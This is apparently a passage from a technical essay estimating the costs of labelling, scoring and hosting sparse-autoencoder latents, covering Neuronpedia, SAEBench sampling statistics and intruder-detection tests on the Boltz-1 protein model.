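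A team that has saved its training activations can avoid most of this cost. A latent with a density of one in ten million should have activated about 300 times in Goodfire's 3 billion tokens, and the team can find those places just by running the finished encoder over the saved vectors. For a dictionary of a million latents, this would take about 36 GPU-hours at a third of an H200's peak speed, or roughly $170, compared with 476 GPU-hours for running Kimi again. Reading 33 TB from disk at one gigabyte per second would take about nine hours, so the team would need faster storage or several machines to keep even a few GPUs busy.

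Compressing the saved vectors reduces the storage they need, but can alter the activations. *CLT-Forge* reduced storage by up to 3.6 times with 8-bit numbers and ordinary file compression. *How Small Can We Go?* tested how compression affects a dictionary's learned latents. One version of 8-bit storage changed the latents less than running the subject model at 16-bit precision did, while simple 4-bit storage changed them more than retraining with a different random seed did. The effect on labels may differ, but 8-bit storage looks like the safer choice.

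Training repeatedly on a smaller set of vectors saves more space but leaves fewer examples for labelling. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 this way. With a 64-fold cut, Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would shrink to 47 million, and a latent that activates once in ten million tokens would appear about five times. The dictionary might not learn such a latent from so few examples, and if it did, the team would have to run the subject model on more text to label it.

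## Neuronpedia and the cost of hosting fifty million labels

Many teams publish their contexts and labels on Neuronpedia, a free website that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created in 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons. At first it included a game in which visitors wrote over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, as Lin recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and turned to hosting latents for researchers. A year later the site had more than 50 million labels, so language models must have written nearly all of them.

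### What the site keeps for each latent

Neuronpedia gives each latent its own page. The page for latent 46012, in a dictionary for layer 53 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, shows the label "for and let loops with j", written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It also lists the tokens that the latent makes more probable in the model's output. Nearly all of them are forms of the letter "j" or letters for similar sounds in Arabic, Hindi and Thai.

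Finding the promoted tokens takes no text and no calls to an explainer. A program usually calculates

```
score of token t = u_t · d
```

where d is the latent's direction and u_t is the vector from which the model calculates token t's probability. The tokens with the highest scores go on the page.

The same page lists an activation density of 0.017%, based on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each. That is about 122 million tokens, so the latent should have activated about 20,700 times. The site stores only a small selection of such activations and shows the strongest first.

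Other dictionaries get much less text. Neuronpedia used 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens, for one Pythia-70M dictionary. Its instructions for adding a new dictionary use 3.1 million tokens as an example, which is too little text for rare latents.

Generating the pages for one dictionary takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, according to the same instructions. The dictionary in the example has about 32,000 latents, so 60 million latents would need roughly 1,800 such runs. At Sarı's median price of $4.61 an hour for an H200, those runs would cost between $4,000 and $25,000, if "a few hours" means up to three.

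Visitors can search the labels by meaning, which requires an embedding of every label. At ten tokens per label and the $0.13 per million tokens that Paulo and colleagues assumed, embedding 50 million labels would cost about $65. At 1,000 four-byte numbers per embedding, the embeddings would take up 200 GB. Visitors can also enter a sentence to find the latents that respond to it, test a single latent on their own text, or steer the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations while it generates text. These features need a running copy of the subject model, which costs far more than storing the data.

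### Storing the data

In March 2025 Lin put the size of the public data at over 4 TB, with more than 60 million latents, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations from 11 models. Dividing these figures gives rough averages:

```
storage per latent     = 4 TB / 60 million       ≈ 67 KB
activations per latent = 3 billion / 60 million  = 50
storage per activation = 4 TB / 3 billion        ≈ 1.3 KB
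```

An "activation" here is probably a whole text with the latent's value on every token. A 128-token text would take 1.3 KB at about ten bytes per token. The earlier estimate of 10 KB per latent assumed 40 contexts of only 32 tokens, which explains most of the difference.

At perhaps 50 bytes each, the 50 million labels take up 2.5 GB, less than a tenth of a percent of the total, so a researcher who wants only the labels could store them all on a phone.

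Fifty activations per latent are enough for an explainer's prompt, but Paulo and colleagues used 140 contexts to write and test each label. A researcher would have to run the subject model again to repeat their full procedure.

By late November 2026, Neuronpedia had more than 5 TB of data and listed 43 models. The data grew much more slowly than the number of models, probably because many newer releases cover only one layer. The site now also hosts 8.6 million ordinary neurons, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists 1.3 million community labels alongside these neurons, enough to label about 15% of them.

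Amazon's standard cloud storage has long cost about $0.023 per gigabyte per month in the United States. At that rate, 4 TB costs $92 a month and 5 TB costs $115. Neuronpedia serves its latents from a Postgres database, which needs faster disks. If those disks cost $0.115 per gigabyte per month, 4 TB would cost $460 a month, not including backups and the machine that runs the database.

Lin's budget in early 2024 was much larger than that. On Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, Lin asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year, including $3,000 to $5,000 a month for expenses such as inference servers and databases. At the time, GPT-2 small was the only model on the site. At 67 KB each, its roughly 295,000 latents would take up 20 GB, which would cost less than 50 cents a month to store at Amazon's standard rate. Storing even the 4 TB of 2025 would have used only 2% to 3%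 of the server budget, so nearly all of it must have been for running computers.

### Keeping larger models running

Live inference is expensive because a server has to keep the subject model in memory even when no one is using it. GPT-2 small takes up about 0.25 GB with 16-bit weights, and in 2024 Lin ran it without a GPU. Lin also wanted to offer GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many parameters, but it would have needed a GPU with a lot of memory.

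Neuronpedia has since added much larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, for which it began offering live inference in November 2025, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. At 16-bit precision, this model's weights take about 140 GB, which leaves no room on an H200 for the dictionary or the users' texts. Two H200s cost about $6,700 a month at Sarı's median price, more than Lin's whole server budget in 2024. If the weights were compressed, one H200 might be enough, at about $3,400 a month.

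The encoder and decoder of a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B take up about 1.9 GB of memory in 16-bit numbers. Keeping one such dictionary loaded for each of the 42 layers would take 79 GB, more than four times as much as the model.

Neuronpedia runs a separate copy of its inference program for each model. If each of the 43 models ran on its own H200, the GPUs would cost about $145,000 a month. The real cost is presumably far lower, because small models can run on cheaper hardware and the site doesn't offer live inference for every model. In December 2025, for example, visitors to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page could browse the latents but not run the model.

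The monthly cost of hosting therefore has two parts:

```
hosting per month = N × 67 KB × storage price + cost of the running servers
```

The first part grows with N, the number of latents, but is small. The second depends mainly on the number and size of the models running. Adding a million latents for a model that is already running costs about $1.50 a month at Amazon's standard storage rate, or $8 on the faster disks. Adding a new 70-billion-parameter model costs thousands of dollars a month, even if its dictionary is small.

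A single request costs very little by comparison. Neuronpedia initially allowed up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request for Llama 3.3 70B. An H200 running at a third of its peak speed would process these 1,024 tokens in about 0.4 seconds, at a cost of a twentieth of a cent.

### A faster engine and limits on use

In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the program that now runs its models. It extends the serving program vLLM, which on its own gives access only to the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer. Interp-engine can read and change activations at 34 kinds of places in a model.

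Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reports that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large model. In a demonstration on the same model, it finished a single task about seven times faster. Throughput can improve more than the speed of one task because vLLM processes many users' requests together.

The extra speed lets Neuronpedia raise its rate limits, accept longer texts and host larger models. It does not make an idle GPU cheaper, since the model still takes up the same amount of memory. How much money the engine saves depends on how busy the old servers were. Lin reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that the whole site reached a record 100,000 calls a day to its programming interface in mid-2025. This is an average of slightly more than one call per second, and some of those calls probably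 only read from the database.

As of its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Neuronpedia had no ads and no plans to charge users, so heavy use raises its costs without bringing in money. It saves search and steering results so that reopening or sharing one doesn't use the GPU again. Without the saved copy, the user would wait about ten seconds longer, or much longer if the GPUs were busy.

Rate limits stop one user from using all the capacity. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide lists a limit of 240 steering requests per hour. At that rate, trying each latent once takes almost three days for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 174 days for a million. Researchers who need more can ask for a higher limit, which Neuronpedia grants for a set period without charge.

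It is better to download stored data in bulk than to send one request per latent. At 100,000 calls a day, fetching 60 million latents one at a time would take 600 days. Neuronpedia therefore offers files for bulk download, partly "to avoid hammering our server" (*API and Exports*). In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) again asked users to download these files instead of requesting latents individually.

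Bulk downloads reduce the load on the database, but the host still pays for the data transfer. Amazon usually charges about $0.09 per gigabyte for data that leaves its network, so downloading all 4 TB once would cost about $360, almost four times as much as storing it for a month. Most researchers need only a few dictionaries, which cost much less to transfer. They can also load the files into their own copy of Neuronpedia, whose code has been public since March 2025, and pay for their own GPU if they need live inference.

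### Shorter labels from lists of tokens

Neuronpedia also writes labels itself. In June 2025 it introduced a method called np_max-act-logits, because its previous main method, based on OpenAI's 2023 prompt, often missed what a latent does to the output. The explainer still gets the tokens that activate the latent most, but it now also gets lists of the tokens that the latent promotes and the tokens that come immediately after its strongest activations.

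The list of following tokens is useful for latents that predict a particular word or symbol. One latent in Gemma 2 2B was active just before the number 8. With the old method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", based mainly on the tokens where the latent was active. The new method produced the label "say 8", because every following token was an 8. The promoted tokens would not have helped, since they were unrelated to the number 8.

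The promoted tokens did help with another latent, which the old method described as a mixture of locations, political words and code. They were all cities, and the new label was "cities". For a third latent, "sounds" replaced a 23-word description. The explainer is prompted to avoid filler such as "tokens related to", and a program then tidies up its answer.

Cutting the output from 100 tokens to five saves only about $48 per million labels at Claude Haiku 5.5's price. The main benefit of shorter labels is that they are easier to read, especially in diagrams that show dozens of latents at once.

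Lin warns that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, because it favours short answers and often works from lists of tokens without their full context. Lin had found no clear example of this, but the evidence for the method is also limited to a few examples, without scores. Standard tests may not suit its labels. For a latent labelled "say 8", fuzzing would mark the token before the 8, and a scorer that took the label to mean the number itself would reject a correct example.

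Neuronpedia ran the method only on layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last ten. It used Google's transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that learns to reproduce the computation in part of a layer. At 16,384 latents per layer, the total is about 164,000 labels, or 0.3% of the 50 million.

### Estimated cost of the labels and scores

Neuronpedia has not published what its labels cost, so the figures below are estimates for 50 million latents. They are based on EleutherAI's published prices and, for comparison, the late-2026 prices of Haiku 5.5.

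| Work | Price per million latents | Estimate for 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, GPT-4o mini | $160 | $8,000 |
| Labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $170,000 |
| Labels, Haiku 5.5 | $350 | $17,500 |
| Detection on 5 contexts, GPT-4o mini | $125 | $6,250 |
| Detection on 100 contexts, Llama 3.1 70B | $5,880 | $294,000 |
| Fuzzing on 100 contexts, Llama 3.1 70B | $6,760 | $338,000 |
| Detection and fuzzing on 100 contexts each, Haiku 5.5 | $3,900 | $195,000 |

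The lowest labelling estimate, $8,000 for all 50 million labels, is probably closest to what Neuronpedia and its partners paid. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled the Gemma 3 latent and GPT-4o mini labelled a Pythia latent, and both are cheap models. Lin's 2024 budget put about the same amount towards two months of servers.

Scoring the labels thoroughly, using detection and fuzzing with Llama, would have added $632,000, two and a half times what Lin asked for to run the whole project for a year. Lin and Chanin describe labelling with a frontier model as expensive and scoring as even more expensive. Today the same tests would cost about $195,000 with Haiku at full price, or roughly $39,000 if the calls were batched and nearly all of them hit the cache.

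Relabelling adds to the cost over time. In November 2025 Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for Gemma 2 with ones from a newer method and added some for a larger model. The dictionaries it listed have about two million latents in total, and labelling them all with Haiku would cost about $700. Each new label also needs its own score, and running both tests on two million labels would cost about $7,800.

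### How many labels have scores

Neuronpedia appears to have scores for only a tiny share of its labels. While collecting data for *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen found large stored scoring runs for only one dictionary, which has 24,576 latents and covers layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Even if all of those latents have scored labels, they account for about 0.05% of the 50 million labels.

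Scores were also rare in the Gemma dictionary that Chen checked, which covers layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 12 of its first 1,200 latents, or 1%, had a stored scoring run. There is little reason to expect the same share across the whole site, which would mean about 500,000 scored labels. The runs date from August 2025 to March 2026, which suggests that users requested them one at a time, and visitors may be more likely to open latents with low index numbers. Chen did not search every dictionary, so the true share is uncertain.

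The labels for both the Gemma 3 latent and the Pythia latent show "No Scores". Scores that do exist can be misleading, because simple rules that ignored the label did better than the language models on the stored fuzzing tests.

A visitor can check an unscored label by comparing it with the stored texts or, if the site is running the model, by typing in new sentences. For the label "for and let loops with j", the visitor could try the same loop with j and with another variable to see whether the latent responds to the loop or only to the letter. Neuronpedia doesn't save the results because such tests take little GPU time, so the next visitor has to repeat them.

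## SAEBench and scoring a sample of latents

Most labels on Neuronpedia have no score. A researcher who only wants to know a dictionary's average interpretability can score a random sample of its latents, which costs a dollar or two and gives nearly the same answer as scoring them all. Researchers usually compare dictionaries this way.

### GPT-4o mini as explainer and judge

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents eight tests for comparing sparse autoencoders and reports results for more than 200 dictionaries. The interpretability test takes 1,000 latents from each dictionary, leaving out dead latents, which never activate. GPT-4o mini writes the labels and scores them.

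The subject model first processes 2 million tokens of the Pile in stretches of 128 tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, reran the test and describe how the program then cuts 29 windows of 21 tokens for each latent:

| Use | Strongest activations | Weighted by activation | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 10 | 5 | 0 |
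| Scoring the label | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The program draws the weighted windows at random, with a higher chance for stronger activations, but excludes any as strong as the top ones. These windows give the explainer some moderate activations, which should make the label less narrow.

GPT-4o mini receives the 15 writing windows with the active tokens marked and returns a short label. In a second call, it receives the label and the 14 held-out windows, shuffled and unmarked, and lists the ones it predicts will activate the latent. A window counts as active if the activation on any of its tokens exceeds 1% of the latent's highest activation. The score is the share of the 14 windows that GPT-4o mini classifies correctly, so this is detection scoring with all the windows in a single call.

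These scores look better than they are. If the ten random windows are all inactive, a judge that picks none of the 14 windows scores 10/14, or 0.71, whatever the label. A score of 0.80 is only 30% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues measured on balanced contexts is lower, but it is 48% of the way from guessing (0.50) to perfect.

### What one run costs

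Wang and colleagues ran the test on 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents each, using two Nvidia A800 GPUs. It took 8 minutes per dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 9 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 12 for Gemma 2 9B, or 14.5 hours in total. Karvonen and colleagues report 9 minutes for a dictionary of the same size on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Neither team gives a price for the calls to the judge, but it must be small. If each call uses 1,000 input tokens, two calls for each of 1,000 latents use 2 million, which cost about 30 cents at $0.15 per million. If each A800 costs $2 an hour, the GPU time adds another 53 to 80 cents. The GPUs may well cost more than the calls here, unlike with a million latents.

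Wang and colleagues also tested how well latents can steer a model's output. The steering test cost about $5 per dictionary in judge fees for 100 latents and took 15 to 23 hours, because the judge had to rate dozens of generated texts per latent on three criteria. That is about 5 cents per latent, compared with perhaps 0.03 cents for the interpretability test.

### How large the sample has to be

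If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over n randomly chosen latents is

```
standard error = σ / √n
```

With an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 between latents' scores, the standard error of the average score is 0.015 for a sample of 100 latents and 0.0047 for 1,000. In 95% of samples, the measured average should then be within about 0.03 of the true average for 100 latents, or 0.01 for 1,000.

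The number of latents in the dictionary, N, does not appear in this formula. It enters only through a correction for the share of the dictionary that the sample uses up:

```
standard error = (σ / √n) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )
```

| Latents scored | Error with 16,000 latents | Error with 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 |

Making the dictionary 1,000 times larger therefore raises the error by about 3% for a sample of 1,000 and hardly at all for a sample of 100. Labelling 1,000 latents with Claude Haiku 5.5 and scoring each on 100 contexts costs $2.35 regardless of the dictionary's size. Doing this for all 16 million latents would cost $37,600.

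However, a larger dictionary needs a longer collection run. For each latent it scores, SAEBench needs 19 windows in which that latent is active. With 16 million latents and 50 active per token, the average latent would activate only about six times in 2 million tokens. The program would have to process more text or leave out most of the dictionary.

To estimate a dictionary's average score on a fixed budget, it is better to score more latents than to score each one on more contexts. If the average accuracy is 0.85, the assumed standard deviation of 0.15 combines about 0.095 from chance errors on 14 contexts with 0.116 from real differences between latents (the variances add). At Haiku's full price, labelling 1,000 latents and scoring them on 14 contexts each costs about 63 cents. The same money would pay for only 268 latents with 100 contexts each, and the standard error of the average would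 rise from 0.0047 to 0.0074.

Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 latents per dictionary but averaged only a random 100 of the scores. With σ at 0.15, the gap between two dictionaries' averages has a standard error of 0.021, so gaps of less than about 0.04 could be due to chance. The dictionaries' rankings by interpretability and by steering had a weak rank correlation of 0.30. Sampling noise tends to weaken such a correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. Averaging all 1,000 scores would have cut the noise in the interpretability ranking by two thirds without any further scoring.

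The formula covers only the luck of which latents are in the sample, not the shifts that come from the corpus or the explainer.

### Dictionaries that researchers judged by a sample

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. Its evidence on their interpretability came from an earlier study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which covered three layers of Gemma 2 9B. In that study, Gemini Flash labelled and scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries by simulation. Only about a third of these dictionaries were of the type in *Gemma Scope*, so the scores cover at most 0.2% of the released latents.

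The study compared three types of dictionary and found only small differences between their average scores, with much larger variation within each type. It tested the simulator on the same texts the explainer had used to write the labels, so the scores may be too high. SAEBench avoids this by holding out 14 windows.

Five people also rated 405 latents, five from each of 81 dictionaries. Five latents are too few to judge one dictionary, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues pooled the ratings by dictionary type, with 135 latents per type, and the types had similar ratings. With 135 latents, the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about four points, so the ratings could not have revealed a small difference between types.

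In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared the interpretability of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to write the labels and predict activations on held-out text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a difference that large. Templeton and colleagues do not specify which dictionary the latents came from.

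About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they did not activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. A random sample of 100 from the full 34 million would include only about 35 live latents, so an average score means little unless the researchers say which latents they sampled from.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that chooses a layer for each token instead of training on one fixed layer. GPT-4o rated 100 latents per method from 1 to 5 by how clear a pattern it found in the contexts that activated them most strongly. ScopeSAE averaged 4.44, and three other methods averaged 4.25, 4.16 and 4.15. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap between the top two has a standard error of 0.11, so a lead of 0.19 could be chance. ScopeSAE also came first at every other sparsity setting in the comparison, so chance is a less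 likely explanation.

The 100 latents came from those with an activation above 15 and at least four active contexts. For ScopeSAE, 5,319 of 16,384 latents passed this filter, so the 4.44 figure covers only about a third of the dictionary. Zeng and colleagues call all 5,319 "interpretable", but the filter measures only how strongly and how often a latent activates.

### Ten latents in a million

A sample is of little use to someone looking for a particular latent. If k latents in a dictionary of N are of interest, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is approximately

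```
P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k
```

If ten latents in a dictionary of a million are of interest, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including any of them. The sample would need 67,000 latents for a 50% chance and 259,000 for a 95% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding all ten, a team would have to label 99.5% of the dictionary.

The same problem rules out search. A search for "train delays" can find the latent for late trains and lost parcels only if that latent has a label, and labelling a sample of 1,000 from a million leaves 99.9% of latents without one.

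Rare kinds of latent are also hard to study by sampling. If 1% of latents respond to computer code, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and their average score has a standard error of 0.047. If a sample that size contains no latents of some kind, a dictionary of a million could still contain up to about 3,000 of them.

### Sampling by activation density

Stratified sampling helps with rare kinds of latent that a program can recognise without labels. The team divides the dictionary into groups, or strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Activation density is a convenient basis for the groups because it is already known from the collection run.

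Very frequent latents show why this is worth doing. In the dictionaries of about 131,000 latents that Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 79, were active on more than 10% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 latents would include fewer than one of these on average. But 79 such latents would account for an average of about eight activations per token, in dictionaries with fewer than 100 active latents per token. Anyone looking up the latents active on a page of text would see them constantly. Earlier work had also found that frequent latents tend to be less interpretable in some dictionaries.

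To get an average for the whole dictionary, the team weights each group by its share of the latents:

```
average        = Σ W_h × (average score in group h)
standard error = √( Σ W_h² × σ_h² / n_h )
```

W_h is the group's share of the dictionary, σ_h is the standard deviation of its scores, and n_h is the number of latents sampled from it. The table below applies the formula to a made-up dictionary of a million latents, with σ_h set to 0.15 in every group.

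| Activation density | Latents | Random sample | Standard error | Stratified sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 600 | 0.0061 | 400 | 0.0075 |
| In between | 398,000 | 398 | 0.0075 | 400 | 0.0075 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1061 | 200 | 0.0106 |
| Whole dictionary | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0047 | 1,000 | 0.0054 |

For the same money, the error for the most frequent latents falls by a factor of ten, while the error for the whole dictionary rises only slightly.

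The team can also weight each group by its share of all activations instead of its share of latents. This gives the average quality of the labels a user sees when reading text, which may differ a good deal from the average over latents because a few latents are active very often.

Strata also make it fairer to compare dictionaries of different sizes. Lieberum and colleagues measured densities in dictionaries with 16,000 to 524,000 latents and found that most latents became rarer as the dictionaries grew. If rare latents are easier or harder to label, a larger dictionary's average score will change for that reason alone. Comparing latents of similar density separates the effect of rarity from other effects of dictionary size.

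### Labelling only the latents that fire

A user interested in a specific text or concept can label the relevant latents on demand instead of labelling a sample. Templeton and colleagues did this to check whether their dictionaries had latents for particular elements, cities, animals and foods. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token, and had Sonnet label only those. A person then judged whether any of the labels specifically described the concept.

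At Haiku's price of $0.00035 per label, checking a concept with five labels costs less than a fifth of a cent, and checking 1,000 concepts costs $1.75. Labelling all of the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary would cost about $4,200. Labelling the five strongest latents on every token of a 1,000-token document would take at most 5,000 labels, and fewer in practice because the same latents recur.

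The strongest latents are not always the most useful ones to label. Templeton and colleagues also ranked latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the model's choice between two next words:

```
attribution = a × (g · d)
```

Here a is the latent's activation, d its direction, and g the gradient, which measures how the model's preference for one word over the other changes with the activation vector. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model must complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". Of the two latents with the highest attribution, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. Ranking by average activation put latents for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone" ahead of the one for sadness. Attribution needs only one extra backward pass through the subject model, so it can save a user from paying for labels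 that do not help.

Labelling on demand still requires a collection run beforehand, and the team must keep contexts for every latent because it can't know which ones users will ask about. At 10 kilobytes per latent, the contexts for 12 million latents take up 120 GB, which costs less than $3 a month at Amazon's standard storage rate. Users pay the full token price because they won't want to wait for a batch, but the team can save each label so nobody pays for it twice.

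The method finds only latents that activate on the text the user supplies, and it cannot find a latent that the dictionary never learned. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. In general, a dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is a little less than once per 12 million tokens for 12 million live latents. A user will usually find no dedicated latent for a much rarer concept, however many labels the team pays for.

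## Choosing which latents to judge in a protein model

Labelling on demand works when a user already has a text or concept in mind. A researcher looking for patterns nobody has thought of yet has to test latents without knowing which are worth the money. Two biologists did this for a model of protein structure, using a test that doesn't need a label. They reported the measured cost and two cheap signals that could have reduced it.

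### Intruder detection

A low detection score can mean that a latent has no clear pattern, or only that the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. In their test, intruder detection, a judge receives five numbered texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. For the hypothetical latent that responds to delays, the four texts might mention a late train, a cancelled flight, a lost parcel and a stranded ferry, and the intruder might be a recipe.

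The program marks the active tokens in the four activating texts and about as many random tokens in the intruder. The four activating texts in each trial come from the same tenth of the latent's activation distribution, and the trials cover all ten. The latent's score is the share of trials in which the judge finds the intruder, so guessing gives 0.2.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and found the intruder 65% of the time. They then compared their accuracy on each latent with the automatic scores:

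| Automatic method | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The comparison favours intruder detection because the people and the model did the same task. Intruder detection also requires a capable judge. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64.

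Example embedding, the last method in the table, replaces the judge with an embedding model of 22 million parameters. The program takes a query text and calculates

```
difference = average similarity to activating texts
             − average similarity to non-activating texts
```

where similarity is the cosine similarity used in embedding scoring. If the latent has a clear topic, the difference should be positive for a query that activates the latent and negative for one that doesn't. The score measures how reliably the differences separate the two kinds of query.

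Embedding 100 contexts for each of a million latents would take about seven minutes on an H100 running at a third of its peak speed, and would cost roughly 25 cents. Like embedding scoring, the method is weak on latents that respond to particular words, but its scores matched human judgments about as well as detection scores did, so it could be useful for a first rough ranking.

### A bill of $28.76

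*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied intruder detection to Boltz-1, an open model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain, called a residue, takes the place of a token here. The dictionary has 2,048 latents and covers layer 20 of the 48 in Boltz-1's main network.

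Jedryszek and Crook sampled 150 latents that activate fairly rarely, and 141 of them passed a screen for activation density. Each trial used five windows of 33 residues, with the protein's name and nearby annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged about 40 trials for a typical latent.

They also changed how the program marks the intruder. When the marks were in random positions, a rule that used only those positions could find the intruder in 80% of trials. Copying the positions from another window that activates the latent reduced the rule's success rate to 20%, the same as guessing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes a similar problem with marks in fuzzing.

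The 5,640 trials used 6.24 million input tokens and 2.59 million output tokens. The total fits a batch price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens:

```
input:   6.24 million × $1.50 / million = $9.36
output:  2.59 million × $7.50 / million = $19.43
total                                   ≈ $28.79   (measured: $28.76)
```

Seventeen latents passed, meaning the judge found the intruder in at least half of their trials. The cost was $1.69 per passing latent. The threshold is strict, since 61 latents scored significantly above chance.

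Judging one latent by intruder detection cost about 20 cents, so judging a million would cost $204,000. With the same number of tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $6,800 in batches, which is still more than seven times the batch price of detection on 100 contexts and about 39 times the cost of writing the labels. Intruder detection is therefore a poor way to save money on labels. It is more useful for finding out whether a latent has a recognisable pattern, and a team that wants to know this for many latents needs a cheaper way to choose candidates.

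### Ambiguous latents draw longer answers

Output tokens made up two thirds of the bill for intruder trials, because the judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, but they cost very little in detection. An intruder trial averaged about 1,100 input and 460 output tokens, compared with 850 and 12 for a detection call.

The judge needs only a sentence or two when every marked residue in four windows is a tryptophan, but when the windows have no obvious pattern, it tries one idea after another until it reaches the 512-token limit. Most latents in the sample had no obvious pattern.

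Jedryszek and Crook first estimated the output from an earlier run on highly interpretable latents, in which answers averaged 839 characters. The estimate was 2.2 times too low and would have put the total cost at about $18 instead of $28.76. A pilot on a random sample of latents would have avoided the error, provided the program recorded the tokens billed.

Limiting the judge's answers to 16 output tokens per trial would have cut the bill to about $10, but it made the judge much less accurate. Jedryszek and Crook tested the judge on 20 control latents, each known to respond to a particular amino acid. Its accuracy was 0.97 with 512 tokens and 0.17, slightly below chance, with 16.

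The failure occurred because the token limit was short and the program expected only a number, but Sonnet began with an explanation and ran out of tokens before giving one. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 tends to answer with just the number, and it scored 0.86 even with a limit of 16 tokens. A format that forces the judge to return a number might therefore keep much of the accuracy at about a third of the price, but Jedryszek and Crook don't report testing one.

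The researchers built the controls only because nearly every latent in a pilot had scored close to chance. Without them, they could have mistaken the low scores for evidence that the dictionary was uninterpretable. Running 20 control latents costs at most about $4 at the measured rate.

The 512-token limit may affect the results. The judge gives its choice on the last line, so an answer that reaches the limit can end before the choice. This would lower the scores of ambiguous latents in particular.

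### Triage by stability

To decide which latents to judge first, Jedryszek and Crook used the fact that dictionaries trained from different random starting points, or seeds, have partly different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents.

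Latents that reappear across dictionaries tend to be easier to interpret. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and compared latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries with latents that reappeared in at most 5%. The stable latents had higher detection scores, and removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

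Jedryszek and Crook had three dictionaries for the same layer of Boltz-1. They matched each latent in the first with one latent in each of the others and calculated

```
stability = ½ × ( |cos(d₁, d₂)| + |cos(d₁, d₃)| )
```

where d₁ is the latent's direction and d₂ and d₃ are the directions of its matches. A stability of 1 means that both of the other dictionaries contain the same direction.

Only 17 of the 141 latents had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of these passed the intruder test. A random sample of 17 would have contained about two passing latents. Judging only the stable latents would have cost $2.94, or $0.33 per passing latent instead of $1.69.

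The cost per passing latent fell 5.2-fold, more than the 4.4-fold fall in the number of requests, because answers averaged 351 output tokens for stable latents and 473 for the rest. The saving is uncertain with so few latents, and the 95% interval for the saving in requests is 2.2-fold to 8.5-fold.

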